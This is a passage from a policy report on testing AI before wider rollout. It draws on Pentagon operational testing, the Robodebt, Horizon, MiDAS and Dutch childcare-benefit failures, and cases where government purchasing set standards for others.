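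The lower figures for 2025 don't show that weapons got worse. If the earlier rate of 53% still held, four or fewer effective systems out of eleven would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, since a result that low would occur about 6% of the time. DOT&E gives no separate count for reliability, but it blames most of the poor suitability verdicts on unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and weak training.

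The problems that tests miss are harder to count. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is similar to earlier years. The reasons for the shortfalls included systems that reached troops before any operational test, test versions that differed from the ones troops would get, and ranges too small or poorly equipped for realistic missions. In 10 of its 28 reports, the office didn't have enough data for a full verdict. Even a weapon that passes every test can fail when an enemy does something the testers didn't think to imitate.

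Tests are most valuable when someone fixes the faults and then checks the fixes. After tests of a new chemical weapons detector, the programme updated the detector's software to reduce false alarms and added a part to stop it overheating. But in July 2025, a few months before soldiers were due to try out the changes, DOT&E took the detector off its oversight list, saying development had stabilised.

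### Office software in the military

Some of the systems DOT&E examines are much more like the unemployment software than a fighter jet. One is the billing part of MHS GENESIS, the electronic health records system in American military hospitals. The Pentagon began installing the billing software in September 2022, testers examined it in fiscal year 2023, and the system reached the last of the major hospitals in March 2024. DOT&E published its report in February 2025 and concluded that the software was not effective for end-to-end billing.

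Front-desk staff could register patients, but they often left out insurance details because nobody had trained them properly for their new duties. This was the main fault, and a laboratory test could easily have missed it. Colleagues then had to correct the claims by hand, with little help from the software. The testers couldn't examine how staff processed claims, because the staff were still working through a backlog from the old system. The test was useful, and the programme has since dealt with several of the findings. But the test came too late to protect the hospitals, where a very large number of staff had already had to use the system while it was, in effect, still on trial.

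Ordinary office software gets even less attention. The Pentagon has been moving its staff to Microsoft 365, the suite used in the British Copilot trials, and changing how they log in and make phone calls. DOT&E reports that, apart from one cybersecurity assessment, nobody tested any of these projects under realistic conditions in fiscal year 2025. The agency in charge of the new login system didn't pay for operational testing. Cost mostly determines which programmes must go through a full operational test, although the Director can add others, so a cheap product can reach the entire department without one.

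### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts at DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order would leave 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Figures for the office's size before the cuts differ. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, while the letter from Warren's office quotes a GAO figure of 126 posts before the cuts.

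GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced these opinions. But the office's annual report includes an example that supports them. DOT&E was too short of staff to observe the one cybersecurity assessment of the Microsoft software.

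The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because it merged some entries on its oversight list. Programmes that were never on the list may be a bigger worry. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route for prototypes and equipment it wants to field quickly. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Avoiding the tests this way would not require a waiver.

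Congress has pushed back a little. According to the notes to the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a December 2025 law requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. The law also protects several testing programmes until September 2027, unless the secretary sends Congress a plan for cutting them and waits 30 days.

By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's annual reports from the office's public website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from them. The concern has some basis, because the reports do list weaknesses, but the office had written these versions for publication and some had been public for years. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online. Secrecy would also be a problem for a government-first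 rule, because later buyers can't learn from a trial if they can't read its results. Vendors and agencies would both have reasons, some of them good, to keep an AI system's faults secret.

### Testing military AI

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It calls for testing throughout a system's life, because the software and the conditions of its use will change. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had found that the air force still lacked a standard, repeatable way to test AI-enabled systems.

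DOT&E's annual report suggests that the office still lacks much of what testing AI requires. It says it needs more people with skills in software and data analysis to measure how well AI systems perform and how risky they are. It also wants better simulated environments for testing autonomous systems, and proper surveys of the people who operate AI, because surveys are often the only way to find out whether a system tires or frustrates them. The teams that play hackers need more expertise in using AI for cyberattack and defence.

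To save time, DOT&E plans to combine tests that used to be separate and to use data from every stage of a system's life, including the contractor's own tests. This makes sense for AI, since a single test before purchase will soon be out of date. But it weakens the legal separation between contractor and tester, because keeping the contractor's staff out of the final test matters less if most of the evidence comes from the contractor. DOT&E would at least need the contractor's raw data, including failures, rather than a summary.

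Commercial AI models reach the military by a different route. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Its AI strategy of January 2026 then set the aim of making the newest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that year was about what the military may do with a model, not how to test it.)

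Under this policy the military follows the market, which is the reverse of a government-first rule. That order has some merit, because within a month a popular model's millions of users will have run into most of its common faults. But they will have learned little about what happens when an officer relies on the model to summarise intelligence reports, or when an enemy plants misleading instructions in a document the model reads. Thirty days is also very short by the standards of operational testing. Tests of the chemical detector ran from January to August 2024, and DOT&E's report on the hospital billing software came out more than a year after the test, by which time GenAI.mil could have replaced a model several times.

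### How well the military example fits AI

The military tests weapons for its own use. If a rifle jams during a test, the army can have it fixed before buying more, and the soldiers who took the risk belong to the force that gets the better rifle. Under a government-first rule, the people who took the risk would often not be the ones who benefited. The army also needs to know only whether the rifle works for the army, so it doesn't have to predict how well it would work for anyone else.

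Military testers can usually start from a written requirement as well. An army that wants software to find tanks in drone pictures could require it to find 90% of them at two kilometres, with no more than one false alarm an hour. Testers could then have ordinary drone crews use it over several landscapes and in bad weather, and count the misses. A general-purpose model has no such requirement, because its developer doesn't know what people will do with it.

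So testing each high-stakes use would be more sensible than testing "the model". A hospital could write a requirement for drafting discharge letters, and a labour office could write one for assessing claims. This would make a government-first rule workable for products like the unemployment software, but it would not show whether a general model is safe to release to the public.

Frequent changes make even weapons hard to test. For most of fiscal year 2025, the F-35's operational testers could do little with the latest software for the older jets, which was unstable and lacked some functions, and the version for the new computers wasn't fit for operational testing. The F-35 had these problems despite a detailed development plan and a dedicated test team. Commercial AI models change more often, and their developers don't plan the changes around a government's tests.

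Low-rate production has no obvious equivalent in software either. Fighters take a long time to build, so testers have a chance to report before there are very many, although the F-35's testers took too long. A vendor can give an AI model to another million people almost overnight, so any limit on early use would have to come from a rule or a contract. The Pentagon also has less power over an AI developer than over a fighter manufacturer, because most of the developer's customers are outside the military and would hardly notice a bad report from it.

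Even so, a civilian agency could copy several parts of the American system without much difficulty. An official from outside the project could approve the trial plan, ordinary staff could use the software without help from the vendor's engineers, and the legislature could get the unedited results. But the official who judges the results should, unlike the Director, be able to refuse wider use. The agency should also set a numerical limit on early use, such as 5,000 claims until the report is delivered, because a label like "low-rate" can be applied even to 152 fighter jets a year.

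## What inquiries found about the early trials of failed public systems

Inquiries, audits and court cases have shown that people found serious faults early in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon software, but the organisations went ahead anyway, and large numbers of people were harmed. Officials in Michigan and the Netherlands seem to have looked much less for faults in their automated systems, which also harmed large numbers of people.

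### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits each fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that time. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the annual figures their employers had given the tax office. If a person didn't explain a mismatch, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had stated, which was often the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the full-year case, in which the department assigned one twenty-sixth of the annual income to each fortnight.

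Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, A$26,000 in all. She then stops work and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the department would demand 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty.

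Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the royal commission on robodebt and found that very few welfare recipients had incomes stable enough for income averaging to be accurate, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Officials had good evidence of the problem with averaging before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. The figure doesn't show how large the errors were, but it was a strong reason not to bill people using averages. Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the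 law.

In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. A cabinet committee approved the version it received in March, which did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

The department had a financial reason to keep averaging people's income. Its officers had been checking about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and it now planned 866,857 reviews, with expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that the department had enough staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. It could not have carried out the plan without averaging most people's income automatically.

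The department ran a pilot in May and June 2015, first on 1,000 people and then on 1,600. About 60% didn't respond, far more than the budget plans had assumed. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* quotes an email from that May in which an official, Jason Ryman, suggested that people who made no contact were satisfied with the information in the letter. He later conceded to the royal commission that some might never have received it. The letters were about benefits from years earlier, so many people could have moved since then, and the letters initially gave no phone number.

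Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a November 2015 email recorded that it would not go to her. The royal commission thought that either she had heard the results and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to give her bad news. A larger manual programme had already started on 1 July, almost as soon as the pilot ended.

The pilot also differed from the process the department later launched, because officers handled the cases while the online system was still being built. The online system had a limited release in July 2016, the last stage of which covered about 1,000 people. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), nobody had properly evaluated the pilot, and the department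 had put off user testing of the screens until 2017. Scott Britton, a former manager, told the commission, "It wasn't really an option at the time to not deliver."

By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The minister responsible knew by July 2017 of at least two suicides that families believed the scheme had contributed to, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

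The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the system's testing in April 2017. After officials misled him about the legal advice, he also concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department fixed the individual cases but kept using the system.

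The government stopped relying solely on income averaging in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser concluded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court declared the same that month. The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) put the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion, which seems to overlap with the refunds and cancelled debts.

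There is still some dispute over who knew what. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by four others, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the plan to cabinet. The royal commission, however, had concluded that Campbell knew the proposal would mislead cabinet and kept quiet.

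### Horizon

Subpostmasters, who run most British post offices as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began replacing paper accounts at about 14,000 branches with Horizon, a computer system from the company now called Fujitsu, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*.

The Post Office first ran a live trial of Horizon in 300 branches. Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems* reports that subpostmasters responded by warning that "a tragedy was not far away".

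The Post Office and the supplier had tied payments to progress in installing Horizon, and they recorded any fault that might hold up the installation as an "acceptance incident". Incident 376 concerned the integrity of the accounts that branches sent to the Post Office, which Charles Cipione, an expert witness at the public inquiry, called fundamental to the system (Computer Weekly). But at a meeting in June 1999, people working on the project heard that there was no question of a delay, despite serious problems (Computer Weekly). The Post Office accepted Horizon and installed it nationally.

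An error rate that seems tolerable in a trial can ruin many people after a national launch. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in one branch out of 1,000 each week. A ten-week trial in 300 branches would produce about three such shortfalls, which managers could easily blame on unfamiliarity with the software. Across 14,000 branches, the same fault would produce 14 a week, or more than 700 a year.

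The Post Office used Horizon data both to keep its books and to prosecute people. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry documents describe prosecutions from 2000 to 2013 that relied on this data to prove money was missing, and hundreds of subpostmasters had their lives ruined. An occasional discrepancy might be acceptable in bookkeeping if staff investigate and correct it, but it is much more dangerous as evidence of theft. A trial of Horizon as accounting software therefore could not show that its data was reliable enough for a criminal court.

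The legal rules made matters worse. According to Computer Weekly, from 1999 courts had to presume that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence to the contrary. That evidence was hard for subpostmasters to find. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes testimony in which Rod Ismay, a former Post Office executive, admitted that if nobody could identify an error, managers assumed the subpostmaster had stolen the money or made a mistake.

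By July 2026 the inquiry had published only the first volume of its final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. The account of the 1999 trial therefore comes from documents and testimony, not from the inquiry's findings. Post Office Limited's closing submissions on this part of the evidence had two main themes, one of which was what the company knew about problems from piloting and testing.

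### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a US$47 million computer system, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. In many cases it did so without any staff involvement. People who lost such a case could owe a penalty of four times the disputed amount, and the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

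There is no sign that Michigan piloted these automatic findings. In August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). It then reviewed 22,427 earlier cases and overturned 93% of them (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016).

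A fuller review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and the person hadn't appealed. SBAM, a Michigan business association, gives the results separately for cases with and without staff involvement:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
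| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% figure therefore overstates the error rate for computer-only cases as a whole, though 85% is little better. A reversal also shows only that the agency couldn't support its finding of fraud, not that the person had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed a smaller share of the cases handled by investigators, perhaps partly because they got different kinds of cases. It still had to reverse nearly half of them, so putting a person in the process was not enough to prevent unsupported findings.

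Michigan could have discovered the errors by having an experienced officer check 20 of the computer's findings before the agency sent out any accusations. If 85% of the findings were wrong, the officer would probably have rejected about 17 of them.

In Michigan, a fraud finding that nobody appealed could still be wrong. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), judges upheld only 8% of the findings that people appealed. The agency also reversed most of the findings that people hadn't appealed. The state auditor found that the agency hadn't notified people properly in 2014, so many had never had a fair chance to appeal.

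The state refunded about US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), but never properly explained the errors. Records and appeal decisions suggest that some data may have gone wrong when the agency moved it from a 30-year-old computer. Steve Gray, who exposed the false findings as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the falling share of jobless people who qualified for benefits in the state was "baked into the system". He was talking about access to benefits in general, so his comment isn't evidence that anyone intended the false accusations.

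### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications for this benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as an algorithmic system and criticises its use of nationality. According to an official report on the Dutch senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2024), people who already received the benefit kept their old payment until an official had finished the check.

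The model didn't decide by itself that a parent owed money. The damage came afterwards, when the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against parents, as DutchNews.nl reported in *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Random checks would have spread the burden more fairly than the model did, but the parents checked would still have faced the same officials and courts.

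The authority does not appear to have tried the model on a small group first. Amnesty's researchers found that it hadn't assessed the risks to human rights before using the model or taken any steps to prevent discrimination (DutchNews.nl (2021)).

The tax authority took years to correct the problem. It should have deleted its records of people's second nationality in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In July 2020 the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority shut the model down that month because it didn't comply with privacy law. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

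Low-income families were also much more likely to get high scores. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000. This doesn't by itself prove the model was faulty, because poorer parents generally receive larger childcare benefits and their mistakes may cost the state more. To judge the model, the authority would have needed to examine a random sample of applications as well as the high-scoring ones, and compare the rates of real errors between Dutch and foreign parents and between richer and poorer ones.

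### Which failures a better trial could have prevented

| System | Early trial | Wrong outputs a trial could find | Causes a trial could not cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Pilot in 2015, limited release in 2016 | Debts based on wrong fortnightly incomes | No legal basis, concealed warnings, recipients had to disprove debts |
| Horizon | 300 branches in 1999 | Faulty branch accounts | Pressure to avoid delay, courts presumed the computer was right |
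| MiDAS | None apparent | Unsupported findings of fraud | Poor notice to the accused, severe penalties |
| Dutch risk model | None apparent | Possibly, too many needless checks on some groups | Unlawful use of nationality, wrongful demands for repayment |

Michigan had the most to gain from a trial, since its errors were common and nobody seems to have looked for them beforehand. In Australia, a larger pilot would have taught the department little, because it already knew that averaging usually gave a different debt from a proper calculation. Whiteford goes further, arguing in a paper on the scheme that its results were foreseeable and that it was intentional, not the result of mistakes in design or implementation. The evidence supports him at least on averaging, since the expected savings depended on it, but many of the online system's technical faults were probably accidents caused by haste.

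A trial can even make an unlawful system look better. If foreign parents made slightly more errors on their forms, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, a model that used nationality would find more errors per check than one that didn't. An evaluator who counted only errors found would recommend keeping nationality in the model. Someone has to decide before the trial whether the system may lawfully use nationality, because accuracy doesn't determine whether its use is lawful.

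The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to cabinet. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran the scheme, reports that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

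The anti-corruption commission thinks the changes already made to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent a repeat of the misconduct it found. That may be optimistic, because Australian officials already had legal advice against the scheme and a duty to be honest with cabinet. The royal commissioner wrote that lasting change would depend on the will of the government of the day.

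A government-first rule would face the same pressures. If the institution running the trial also controls the results, a manager can stop an unfavorable brief from going further, as happened in Australia. An outside official with the power to block wider use would be a better safeguard than more trial participants.

### When silence counts as guilt

Three of these systems left people to prove official findings wrong. This was unfair, and it also spoiled the evidence officials might have used to find the errors.

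In 2017 the Australian government defended Robodebt by saying that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% its error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the department usually raised a debt against people who didn't reply.

Suppose the department sends 1,000 letters and, as in the pilot, 600 people don't respond. It raises debts against all 600. Of the 400 who reply, half show that they owe nothing and half end up with a debt. The department can then report that 80% of its letters led to a debt, even though half of the people whose cases it examined owed nothing. If most of the 600 who didn't respond also owed nothing, well over half of the letters could have gone to people who owed nothing, but the reported figure would still be 80%.

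The Ombudsman found that the 20% rate was consistent with the department's earlier manual process, according to Gizmodo Australia, but the two rates weren't comparable. Under the old process, officers reviewed the files and asked employers for details before raising a debt, so a case that ended in a debt had usually been properly checked. Comparing a new system with the old one is useful only if errors are counted the same way in both.

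Horizon's errors could also look like evidence that the system worked. When a subpostmaster repaid a false shortfall to avoid trouble, it looked like an ordinary debt in the records, and a conviction seemed to confirm that the accounts were right. More such cases could have made managers more confident in the software. In Michigan, fraud accusations that people never received, and so never appealed, counted for years as successful findings.

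A labour office trying out the unemployment software should therefore treat a missing reply as missing information. If 60% of the people in a pilot don't answer a letter, the office should phone some of them to find out why.

### The bias in this evidence

Governments hold inquiries into disasters but rarely into systems that work, so these cases are a biased sample. An ordinary feature of public projects can therefore look like a cause of failure.

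Suppose officials ignore a warning from an early trial in 800 of 1,000 projects. Sixteen of those 800 become scandals, as do four of the other 200. That is 2% of each group, so in this example ignoring the warnings makes no difference. But someone who studies only the 20 scandals will find an ignored warning in 16 of them and may well blame the scandals on that.

Inquiries are also very good at finding warnings. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions. With that much effort, an investigator could probably find warnings about almost any large project, including successful ones. The Australian and British warnings deserve more weight because they were specific. The 2014 comparison identified the fault that later produced the wrong debts, and the Horizon trial raised doubts about the accounts that prosecutors later used in court.

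The cases are therefore good evidence of how a trial can fail to protect people, but not of how often trials fail. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of all the systems that governments tried, including those they quietly dropped. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a pilot that the city stopped, is unusual because it left a detailed public record.

The technology was also much simpler than today's AI. Robodebt's central fault was that it averaged income evenly across 26 fortnights, or however many the employer had stated, and anyone who knew how casual workers earn money could have predicted the result. Horizon was accounting software, and the Dutch model was a statistical one. Nobody can inspect a rule to predict the errors of a language model that reads benefit claims, so a trial on real claims would probably teach officials more than it could have in Australia. The trial might also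 miss more, because the worst errors could be much rarer than those in Michigan. But the officials who kept quiet about Robodebt's averaging would have had the same budget targets, and the same reasons to keep quiet, if the fault had been in a language model.

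## Whether government purchasing has set standards for everyone else

Government purchasing has sometimes changed what everyone else buys, mostly when the government was a very large customer or chose a specification that private buyers were ready to use. The main purpose of a government-first rule is to produce safety data that others can rely on, and there is much less evidence that early government purchases do this.

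A first buyer can influence later buyers through demand, specifications and evidence. If a labour ministry orders software to assess unemployment claims, the income may let the vendor improve it and sell it to insurers more cheaply. The ministry's contract may require the software to give a reason for every refusal, and insurers may copy that clause. The ministry may also record how often the software is wrong, which may help insurers decide whether to buy it. A purchase can have any one of these effects without the others.

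### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines several transistors on one silicon chip. Texas Instruments invented it in 1958, and the first ones went on sale in 1961. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo Moon missions would use them, and the air force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* reports that the Apollo computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each. Although that came to only $4 million to $6 million, it was the industry's largest order until Minuteman overtook it in about 1965.

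*Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) reports total American sales and the government's share of them. Multiplying the two gives the government's spending.

| Year | Total US sales | Government share | Government spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million |
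| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million |

FedTech repeats a claim that NASA alone was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. This doesn't fit Mowery's figures, in which all government buyers together bought 55% in 1965.

Early orders mattered because they made the circuits cheaper. Each time the total number of semiconductor devices ever made doubled, the cost of making one fell by 20% to 30%. After ten doublings, a device would cost 3% to 11% as much to make as the first ones. Military buyers paid the high early prices, and private buyers started buying once prices had fallen.

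The government mostly paid for products rather than for their invention. The armed forces funded little of Texas Instruments' original research, and Mowery compares the prospect of a large order to a prize that led the company to invest its own money. The military was also willing to buy from newcomers. In 1959, new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts in semiconductors but accounted for 63% of the industry's sales.

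Integrated circuits might well have succeeded without these orders. Texas Instruments saw their commercial potential from the beginning and built a computer to demonstrate it. Government purchases for Apollo and Minuteman probably brought cheap circuits to market sooner, but no one can measure how much sooner without a comparable case that lacked those programs.

By 1980 commercial chips had overtaken military ones, and the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to catch up. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten, and the programme failed to meet its objectives. Mowery attributes the failure to the government's small share of a market that commercial products by then dominated. The government was buying far more circuits than in 1965, so its influence seems to have depended on its share of the market rather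 than the amount it spent.

### Car safety in the 1960s

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices required by its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). National car safety standards followed two years later, but this sequence does not by itself show that the government tried the devices on its own cars and then extended them to everyone.

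Crash records from the government's fleet could not have influenced Congress's decision to regulate all new cars, because Congress acted before any agency had to buy a car under the purchasing rule. GSA issued its list of 17 devices for cars of the 1967 model year on 30 June 1965. The ban on buying cars without them took effect one year and 90 days after the list's publication, which would be about 28 September 1966. President Johnson had already signed the national law on 9 September.

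The list itself had some influence. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation by a former insurance executive, describes how senators used hearings in July 1965 to press car companies to make the 17 devices standard, or at least available. Two leading senators then backed an amendment that would base interim national standards on GSA's.

GSA's standards, though, were mainly design standards, which specify what a manufacturer must install. Congress instead called for national performance standards, which set a result and let the manufacturer decide how to reach it. For a dashboard, a design standard might require two inches of padding, while a performance standard might limit the force on a passenger's head in a crash.

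Other pressures on Congress were probably stronger. Deaths on American roads had risen from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had attracted wide attention, and General Motors had to admit hiring detectives to investigate him. States had also changed car design through laws rather than purchasing. After New York passed a law on seat belts, the major manufacturers made belt anchorages standard on their 1962 models. They soon agreed to fit front lap belts as standard from January 1964, months before Congress passed the federal purchasing law.

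Once national standards were in place, GSA seems to have stopped holding federal cars to higher standards than other cars. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that GSA "again" set standards above the national ones, and that the Department of Transportation learn from the federal cars when it raised the standards for everyone. GSA's bargaining power was also weaker than its size suggests. Walberg (1968) reports that GSA, when it was short of bids, blamed its difficulties in buying cars on a legal price limit of $1,500 per sedan. The purchasing rule is still in the federal code, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102*.

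### Green buildings in California

The effect of the government's list in the 1960s can't be separated from everything else that was happening to the car industry. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) offers a better test of whether a government's specifications have an effect, because it compares cities that adopted a purchasing rule with cities that did not.

The rules required new city buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), which is run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. LEED gives buildings points for features such as bicycle racks and efficient water use. Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008 to test whether private developers registered more buildings for LEED where only public buildings had to comply. They left out cities that also imposed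 green rules on private developers. They compared each city that had a purchasing rule with cities that had none but were similar in size, population and environmental preferences. They judged those preferences partly by votes on environmental ballot measures.

Private developers adopted LEED faster in the cities with a rule, and more architects, contractors and other professionals there passed the LEED exam. Simcoe and Toffel also found both effects in neighbouring cities that had no rule, which they compared with a separate set of similar cities. This makes the result more convincing. A council might adopt a green rule because its local developers were already going green, but that wouldn't explain a change in neighbouring cities. It doesn't rule out prior enthusiasm as the cause entirely, because such enthusiasm can spread through a whole region.

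The study's estimates are less precise than its sample of 735 cities might suggest, because only about 4% of those cities, roughly 30, had a rule for public buildings by 2008, and the average city had fewer than two private LEED registrations over the eight years.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Developers didn't want to plan a green building without architects who knew the standard, and architects didn't want to study for an exam without clients. The city's own buildings gave architects a reason to learn the standard. The effect was no larger in the greenest cities, where more people would have responded if the rules had worked mainly by raising awareness. It was if anything larger in big cities, although small cities with little competition should have gained most if the rules had worked mainly by lowering suppliers' prices.

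To test the deadlock explanation further, they used green rules in distant cities to estimate how gaining qualified professionals, for reasons unrelated to local developers, affects a nearby market. More professionals led to more LEED buildings. They then used the amount of new construction to estimate the reverse effect, and more LEED buildings led to more qualified professionals. A deadlock requires both effects, so these results fit the explanation but don't prove that a deadlock existed.

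A purchasing rule may have less influence in markets other than green building. Governments account for about a quarter of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and LEED was just becoming the leading standard during the study period. Private developers could also profit from it, since other research had found that certified buildings earn 3% to 5% more rent. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where the government buys little, the product brings its buyers few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature.

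Cities can spread a standard whether or not it achieves its purpose, so LEED's wide adoption doesn't show that it helped the environment. One study of 121 certified buildings estimated that they used 25% to 30% less energy than the national average, but their owners had volunteered the data, and owners of wasteful buildings had little reason to do so.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense ran into this problem when it tried to make commercial computers more secure. In 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Vendors submitted products to the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, whose evaluators assigned each product to a class. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reprints the class definitions, and *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the number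 of evaluations that vendors completed.

| Class | Main requirement, with each class adding to the one above it | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the product failed to reach a higher class | Not listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Logins and audit records make each user accountable | 32 |
| B1 | Labels mark how secret data are, and users can't override the access rules | 28 |
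| B2 | The rules cover the whole system and follow a formal security model | 6 |
| B3 | The part that enforces security is small enough to analyse fully | 5 |
| A1 | No new features, but formal methods verify the design | 4 |

The counts include new versions of the same product and a few databases and network components.

The Orange Book's designers expected vendors to start at class C2 and move up quickly as customers asked for more security. By 1990 only three products had reached class B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM had stopped selling a B2 version of an operating system and given it away. The upper classes existed to keep secret documents from people without clearance. Private companies seldom had that problem, and the controls were awkward to use. In a navy experiment with secure email, one such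 system proved almost unusable.

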